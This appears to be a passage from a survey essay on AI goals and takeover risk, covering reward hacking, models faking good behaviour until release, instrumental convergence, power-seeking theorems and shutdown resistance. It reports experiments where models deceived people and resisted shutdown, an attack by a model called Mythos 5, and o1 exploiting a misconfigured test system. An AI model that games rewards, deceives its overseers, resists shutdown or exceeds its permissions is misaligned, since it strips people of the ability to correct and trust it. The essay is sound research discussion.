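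An AI that pursues the goal its developers intended may even score worse in training than one that pursues a different goal. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 programming tasks and scores its work with automatic tests, but four of the tests contain errors that only an incorrect program can pass. A model that always writes correct programs would fail those four tests and score lower than a model that writes whatever passes.

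| What the model wants | Tests passed | Likely conduct after training |
|---|---|---|
| To write correct programs | 96 | Writes correct programs |
| To pass tests | 100 | Passes any test it meets, including faulty ones |
| To get high scores | 100 | Looks for scores, perhaps by tampering with them |
| To be released, so that it can pursue something else | 100 | Behaves well until it can pursue the other thing |

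A model with no overall goal could also pass all 100 by combining narrow habits, such as writing correct code for most tasks and copying the expected answer when a test looks wrong. Its behavior in an unfamiliar situation would depend on which habits it had.

A company can't tell from the scores alone which of these it will get. Training usually stops well short of the best possible score, and a model that never tries cheating never earns a reward for it. One general goal may be easier to learn than many separate habits, although habits work faster because they require no reasoning about the future. The last row of the table covers a vast number of possible goals, since the "something else" could be almost anything, and some researchers think this makes it more likely. Nobody yet knows how much weight to give each of these considerations.

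Developers also examine a model before releasing it, for example by offering it a high score for doing something harmful. A model motivated by high scores will accept and reveal its motive, but one motivated by being released has a reason to refuse. Such checks therefore remove some bad motives but can favour the most deceptive one.

Some unintended motives might be fairly easy to live with. According to *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, AI systems already show various signs of seeking reward or reinforcement for its own sake. If an AI wanted only a high score, its developers could give it one at almost no cost, on the condition that they had not caught it behaving dangerously.

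### Human text and human drives

AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that this makes human-like motives more likely. The model already understands honesty and helpfulness, so reinforcement learning can attach its motives to those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

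Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If AIs are trained on human data* that human text helps, but not nearly enough. They compare it to hoping that monkeys with typewriters will produce only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is far more likely but still hopeless. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they also argue that learning to imitate any person on request does not make a model like a person, just as an actress who can play a hundred characters need not share the motives of any of them.

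Their pessimism depends partly on comparing training to natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* disputes that comparison and likens training to selective breeding instead. Breeders who want friendly dogs can breed from the puppies that behave that way, and over many generations this has worked fairly well. But breeders also select on behaviour, and dogs have had little to gain by pretending to be friendly.

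Other critics think the fear of AI comes from people projecting human drives onto machines. Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that we can learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI wanting to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people. Her first example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television about OpenAI's GPT-4. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human to do it and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls this wildly misleading.

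Bostrom also warns against projecting human motives onto non-human agents, as people do even with a car that "didn't want to start". His own argument for danger rests on instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, rather than on human-like drives. He avoids calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without one, as people do when they fill in tax returns to avoid trouble.

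Projection can also make people too optimistic. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. But if AI models acquire human motives from human writing, some of what looks like projection may be correct.

### Does intelligence bring kindness?

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could in principle have almost any final goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

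Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that very few combinations are impossible from the much stronger claim that all are about equally likely. Only the stronger claim would help estimate how likely a superintelligence is to be kind, and Bostrom's thesis does not imply it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis to show that AI threatens humanity rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They accept that a system which only looks for ways to reach a given goal could have any goal. But they think an AI able to escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. They imagine that a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays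 the board game Go, realises it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing all humans. They ask why a system that can think of this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, just as humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could have this thought but would rarely act on it. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it unless it changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips in return.

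The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what his critics dispute.

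Häggström says moral insight would make every superintelligence good only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* takes the possibility more seriously. It argues that a vastly intelligent agent might see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%.

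Even a perfectly moral AI might not spare humans. Häggström notes that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, such an AI would have reason to replace human brains with matter that produced more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and almost everything else would be used to produce pleasure.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung examines whether knowing what is right leads an agent to do it. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung argues that internalism would not protect us even if it were true. Internalists accept that a professor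 of ethics could feel no pull to behave well, but they deny that he is making genuine moral judgements. They could likewise deny that an AI was making genuine moral judgements if it called killing wrong and then killed everyone.

In a more modest argument that Dung also discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with other learning abilities, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that learned to be generally intelligent would probably acquire moral abilities too. Dung answers that an AI could be excellent at moral reasoning without caring about its conclusions. He adds that reinforcement learning can make a system excel at almost any reward, including a video-game score that it collects by moving in circles forever. But he leaves open whether an AI could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world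 tasks from just any reward. If it couldn't, general intelligence would put some limits on an AI's goals.

Human experience does not settle how intelligence alone would affect an agent's motives. In a later summary of the article, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But those scientists also had human brains and human upbringings, so their record does not isolate the effect of intelligence.

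### Can alien motives be safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a mix of strange drives. They think a superintelligence with such drives would remake the world to satisfy them, and that human extinction would be a side effect. Complex goals would not make this outcome any better, as Soares illustrates in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*. He imagines an AI that burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that are all different and have no audience.

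Carlsmith isn't sure that AI motives are so alien. When he wrote in late 2025, models had deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but mostly for reasons humans could understand, such as finishing a task or being helpful. The attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 may also have had reasons humans can understand. Carlsmith also complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Still, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them, so his main argument grants that AI motives are alien.

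Carlsmith agrees that an AI free to reshape the whole future would need almost exactly the right goals, because a powerful optimiser could turn a small error in them into a disaster. But he thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI only has to choose acceptably in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training. The second AI has an alien motive, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation where the difference matters. Similarly, image-recognition programs make mistakes no human would make, but they can still recognise cats in new photographs reliably enough.

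Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always gain something from more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but does not show that it will try. Like an employee who considers stealing from her company, it may be fairly content, dislike what it would have to do, or fear the consequences of failure. These considerations matter little if takeover is easy and certain to succeed, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be for a superintelligence. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of less powerful AIs, which could help people make later AIs safe.

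Carlsmith sees serious problems with his own proposal. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying. An aversion to lying will give way when the stakes are high if it is too weak, and may make the AI useless if it is too strong. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations and to rule out that it is only pretending to behave well. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such an approach could work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are more intelligent than humans and have strange drives.

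## What can be predicted without knowing an agent's final goals?

Agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. His sand-counting and pi-calculating machines, for example, both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons people give for expecting trouble even from agents with harmless-sounding goals, but several philosophers now dispute it.

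In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, and that they would tend to defend themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom's thesis, which is a little more cautious, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares this to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity. Survival is not necessary in itself, but it may become necessary for an agent that pursues a particular end for a long time in particular surroundings. Anyone who uses convergence to predict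 an agent's behavior therefore has to know when it fails.

### Survival, unchanged goals and resources

An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It loses that reason if its survival makes no difference to the goal or works against it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the extreme example of an agent that wants only to kill itself. Bostrom describes a more realistic exception, a software agent that can copy itself and so need not care about any particular copy. In his later essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro accepts that losing one of many copies is less serious, but predicts that each copy will usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

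Agents also have a reason to keep their final goals. In Häggström's example, a machine that aims to make paperclips would conclude that changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers this reason even more basic than survival for software agents, since a successor with the same goals could carry on the work. But an agent may gain by changing its goals when others respond to what it wants. If potential partners do not trust it to keep a bargain, it may benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting them verify the change. Similarly, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that criminal systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. An agent may also simply want to have different goals. For example, some people who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

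Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project, and Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal can want unlimited amounts of them. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking that it had counted correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

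The argument works only if the agent gives up almost nothing to get resources. An agent without the technology to gather them easily may not bother, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything. Time matters too. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to stop and develop advanced technology on the way. Even intelligence, which Bostrom also includes among the convergent goals, can take more resources than it is worth. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims around until it attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock, and then digests part of its own brain.

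### From what is useful to what an agent will do

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one that he thinks the argument for expecting catastrophe needs.

- Goal realisation: some things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
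- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow could use a billion dollars too, but he is not trying to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and power with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there will be few is already assuming something about its desires. He seems only partly right, because although an agent's desires determine whether it minds hurting people, greater ability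 reduces the time and risk involved in almost any project.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with most goals. He starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Promoting a goal seems to mean making it more likely, but that requires an alternative to compare with. Suppose a man will certainly get a job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, yet it makes him no more likely to get it than not writing to her. Sharadin therefore holds that an action promotes a goal only relative to a specified alternative. Writing to the head promotes the man's goal compared with writing to the college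 president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean.

How worrying it is that an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another depends on the alternative. Whatever someone wants, they are more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but that is a reason to fear them only if they have no other options. Sharadin accepts that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. However, agents will rarely face that choice, and people could make it rarer by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount. Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that almost every agent has a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, because he says this is false for many goals. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a million dollars is no more useful to him than one dollar.

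Bostrom's example of the paperclip counter suggests the reply that Sharadin could use a million dollars to pay someone to confirm that he had really bought gum. The benefit would be tiny, but an agent with nothing else to do would still pursue it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an agent gives up by pursuing such benefits, and about how many goals have a deadline or a point at which more effort is useless. Sharadin thinks that dangerous instrumental reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak, but even a weak reason can decide what an agent does if nothing the agent cares about counts against it.

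People usually argue that advanced AIs would care too little about humans because they would be misaligned. Thorstad objects that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. A catastrophe would require an AI that cared far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or that wanted something else enough to outweigh that concern. He doesn't think the usual examples of misalignment come close to showing either. In one example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. He also asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours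 to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but not what it would do if it could carry the plan out. When asked, Mythos 5 could also recognise that an attack would harm real people, but it often attacked anyway. These attacks were very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still say that nobody has demonstrated catastrophic goal pursuit. But Mythos 5's behaviour makes a model's good answers much less reassuring.

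### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Other researchers have tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its model of the agent's world, a Markov decision process, has the same parts as Ng and Russell's: situations (here called states), actions and the probabilities that link them. There are finitely many states, each with a reward, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function unspecified and ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

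Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. It cares only about where it ends up. If the values it assigns to the four end states come independently from the same distribution, and there are no ties, each state is equally likely to be the best. Shutting down is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on offered 99 end states instead of three, it would be best with probability 99/100.

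Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in state *s*, they average over possible reward functions *R*:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single state. A far-sighted agent that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three.

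An action that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route gives access to three end states, while another reaches two of them more directly. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the agent most wants the state that the direct route doesn't reach.

The theorem does not require random values. A reward function might give 10 to being off and 5, 2 and 1 to A, B and C. An agent with these rewards shuts down. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and staying on is better in the 18 that give the 10 to A, B or C. Any four different numbers produce the same result. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of this kind. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the states connect, if a set of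 options contains a copy of a smaller set, the larger set is better under at least as many rearrangements as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the states make it better to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

### What the theorem assumes about goals

The vote counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but an agent's designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Suppose the designers in the small example succeed half the time in making shutdown the most valuable state, and otherwise produce random values. Staying on would then be best with probability 3/8 rather than 3/4, though the vote would still be 18 to 6.

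Thorstad argues that the rearrangements tell us very little about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would make one of these crimes the best option, but it isn't just luck that he prefers to help. He thinks an AI capable of moral learning, with reasonably good training, could likewise end up preferring shutdown to harming humanity, for reasons unrelated to the number of alternatives. This is a strong objection to treating 3/4 as a forecast. The figure is at most a prior for someone who knows nothing about how the agent came to exist. How far training moves an AI from that prior is much less clear, since AIs with many different goals could score well in training.

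Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the small example has twelve end states, and the best one is in Dreamland with probability 9/12. If agents would head for Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would notice that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, counting states isn't enough to predict that they will avoid shutdown.

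Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends survival as a convergent goal without relying on counting. He suggests that an agent that stays on could usually get the same results as one that is off by doing nothing, so staying on gives it everything that shutdown offers and other options besides. It could presumably count sheep too, so Dreamland does not affect the argument. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. Sitting idle after refusing to shut down would not be equivalent to shutting down for an agent that wants people to be able to switch it off, and developers may try to build such an agent.

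Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking to disempower humanity. An agent trying to take over would have a reason to resist shutdown, but so would an agent that wanted to save the whales. Having more power, in the theorem's sense, only puts an agent in a better position to achieve whatever it wants. Turner and colleagues go further only in a conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

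Later work shows that the theorem does not depend on perfect optimisation, which real AI systems rarely achieve. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, including any based on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that, to the extent that trained systems optimise the reward function used in training, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that function. However, the agent that ran to the coin's old position shows that a trained system may be optimising something else.

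### If desires were random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could want anything, and asks what it would do if its desires were random. He gives each way the world might turn out a number for how strongly the agent desires it. An observer expects the same number for every possible world, thinks each number is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. In a one-off decision between any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, if it had to choose between exterminating humanity and gardening, it would be no more likely to choose extermination.

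When an agent has more options or makes a series of decisions, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow finds three such biases. One favours actions that leave less to chance, if the values the agent assigns to outcomes follow a normal distribution. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is seldom very high or low. An action with a certain outcome has the full value of that outcome, so it is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. This bias does not obviously favour becoming more intelligent, because an agent cannot be sure what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

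Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes its desires now. It can get *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, or *a* with new ones. If the values of these three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that the best one requires keeping its old desires.

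The last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices, for much the same reason that the agent in the small example usually stays on. But Gallow shows that this bias can conflict with survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. If its desires are random and it commits to a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to begin with roulette than with the safe option, because many more plans begin with roulette.

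Gallow supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, at least for many decisions, but finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. He also warns that a bias towards a choice doesn't make that choice likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

Gallow's results depend on his assumption that desires are random, just as the theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. An agent that wants paperclips values any two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, so an observer who learns how much it values one world can infer a lot about how much it values others. Gallow rules out this kind of pattern by assuming that the values are independent. Most human goals have such a pattern, as do most of the goals that worry Bostrom. Resources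 could be useful for a large share of patterned goals even if they are not useful for completely random ones.

### Which agents would take risks for power?

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow. In his model, an observer knows that the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes, but has no reason to think it favours one outcome over another and cannot rule out any set of goals. Tarsney measures power by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can produce. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent produce every distribution the other does, and some more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. If that situation expands its options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

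Gallow complained that it is easy to make power valuable by definition. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then everyone has a use for it, just as everyone has a use for free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his basic results are simple, but replies that they also show that an agent would sometimes give something up, or take a risk, to gain power.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will do in all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0, expects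 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. An observer can't tell which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

This difficulty disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no situation would be better for it, and nearly absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents would do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky.

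Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power if it might fail and end up much worse off. The small example can give a rough idea. Suppose someone is about to shut the agent down, and it can resist. If it succeeds, it gets the best of A, B and C. The values of A, B, C and being off are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If failure has the worst possible value, 0, the agent will resist only when its chance of success multiplied by the value of the best of the three is greater than the value of being off. The probability that it resists is then 3/4 of its chance of success. If failure only leads to the shutdown that would have happened anyway, the agent loses nothing by trying, so its chance of success doesn't affect whether it resists.

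| Chance that resistance succeeds | Probability that the agent resists if failure is the worst outcome | Probability that it resists if failure only means shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 75% |

The exact figures depend on values being spread evenly. An agent that was hard to please, and found being off almost as bad as the worst outcome, would resist even with a much lower chance of success. But the table shows that greater ability could make an agent much more likely to resist even if its goals stayed the same.

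An agent might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney suggests that this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, as far as an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences can tell, so agents may still seek power more often than not. Developers who train an AI to avoid seeking power do know something about its preferences, though they may not know how well the training has worked. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

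### What convergence predicts about conduct towards humans

Convergence best supports predictions about how an agent would treat people who try to switch it off or change its goals. The agent will probably resist if its goals extend into the future and it can keep pursuing them at little risk and without sacrificing anything else it values. An agent that disables its operators to stop them from interfering is targeting them, even if it bears them no ill will. An agent that also values human control, or expects to lose more by resisting than by giving in, may accept shutdown.

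Predicting how an agent will affect others requires further premises. Tarsney notes that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each has absolute power over the toppings, because the others will go along with any suggestion. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way. Gallow points out that humans may threaten an agent's plans in some ways and help them in others. Whether an agent's search for resources would harm people, and whether the agent would benefit from removing them as a threat, depends on its circumstances as well as its goals.

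An agent can help people solely because doing so serves some other goal. Bostrom imagines that a machine calculating pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not. A long record of such help would therefore be weak evidence of how the machine would act once it no longer needed people.

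## Would an agent indifferent to humans leave them alone?

Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Many people instead conclude that an indifferent agent would ignore humans, because it gains nothing by hurting them.

### How indifference could kill

Humans need breathable air, fresh water, a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and food that ultimately comes from plants growing in sunlight. An agent could take all of this away without going near anyone. The argument that it would do so has four steps.

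- The agent has at least one goal that more matter and energy would always help it achieve.
- It can gather them on the scale of a planet or a star without human help, and nobody can stop it.
- Activity on that scale makes Earth uninhabitable.
- The agent gives no weight to human survival, so it gives up nothing to prevent this.

These deaths would be incidental harm, because the agent would have done the same on an empty planet.

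The second step requires technology that does not yet exist. Current AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with power, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. Even an indifferent AI therefore has a practical reason to keep some people alive. It loses that reason once robots can mine, build and repair everything it needs, including more robots.

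Industry of this kind could ruin Earth long before it reached the scale of a star, because machines give off heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose an agent's fusion plants released a tenth as much heat as the absorbed sunlight, which is about 600 times the rate at which people use energy now. Earth would have to warm by about 6°C to radiate the extra heat away, and melting ice and other knock-on effects would warm it further. Industry growing at 2% a year would take more than three centuries to reach that level, but if it doubled every year it would take less than ten years. Three or four more doublings would bring the warming to around 50°C.

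An agent could avoid this by moving its industry into space, but it might then want the Sun's light. It could surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's output. Earth would then receive mostly the collectors' waste heat, as infrared radiation that plants cannot use.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight, rather than every superintelligence stopping at a few gigawatts. He gives several reasons to expect that at least one would want it all. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find that the easiest way to get something done was to build a successor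 that wasn't lazy.

Yudkowsky also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. His example is a 2024 hacking exercise in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured part of the test system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal with no limit. His point about companies seems stronger, because it requires only one AI among many to have such a goal, provided the others don't restrain it.

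### Does it help that space is so big?

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the Solar System is so large. They are right that Earth is a tiny part of what is available. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An agent that wanted raw material could get more than 300,000 Earths' worth from the Sun.

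Earth's share of the sunlight is even smaller. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight passes through an imaginary sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². The radius is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and the distance about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so Earth's share is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An agent with a Dyson sphere could leave a hole for Earth and still keep more than 99.9999999% of the sunlight.

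Yudkowsky uses the same figure to argue the opposite. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune would be about $77. He would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he would give it to any particular person who asked. Similarly, an agent that left the hole would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted and would get nothing in return. If it gives exactly zero weight to humans, even the smallest loss is a reason not to spare them.

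An indifferent agent can use both Earth and the rest of the Solar System, as long as it gets more from Earth than it uses in the process. This is a convincing reply to the argument that such an agent would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. As Yudkowsky notes, an agent that did care about humans would not need a large Solar System to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take considerably more, but still only part of Earth's sunlight.

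For an AI built on Earth, the main drawback of sparing people may be delay. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI in a hurry would start building with nearby materials, and it would have to slow down to avoid wrecking the climate or to move people into shelters first. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

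An agent that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe moves some galaxies permanently out of reach every year. Measured in today's distances, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a year's delay loses about 3 / 16,000,000,000 of the region, or about two parts in ten billion. A month's delay loses less than two parts in a hundred billion.

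### Would a tiny amount of kindness be enough?

If sparing humans takes so few resources, an agent that cared about them only slightly might still do it. The best-known debate over this began with Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares writes that he would be happy with a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he thinks that wanting alien minds to get what they want is itself a human value, and that an AI won't acquire this value just because it is a broad and generous one.

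The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he did not dispute this, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms. He uses "kindness" to mean only giving some weight to what existing weak agents want. Humans have this kind of kindness, and he thinks they would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to it. An AI might need only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to spare humans. For comparison, a trillionth of the world's annual income is roughly $100.

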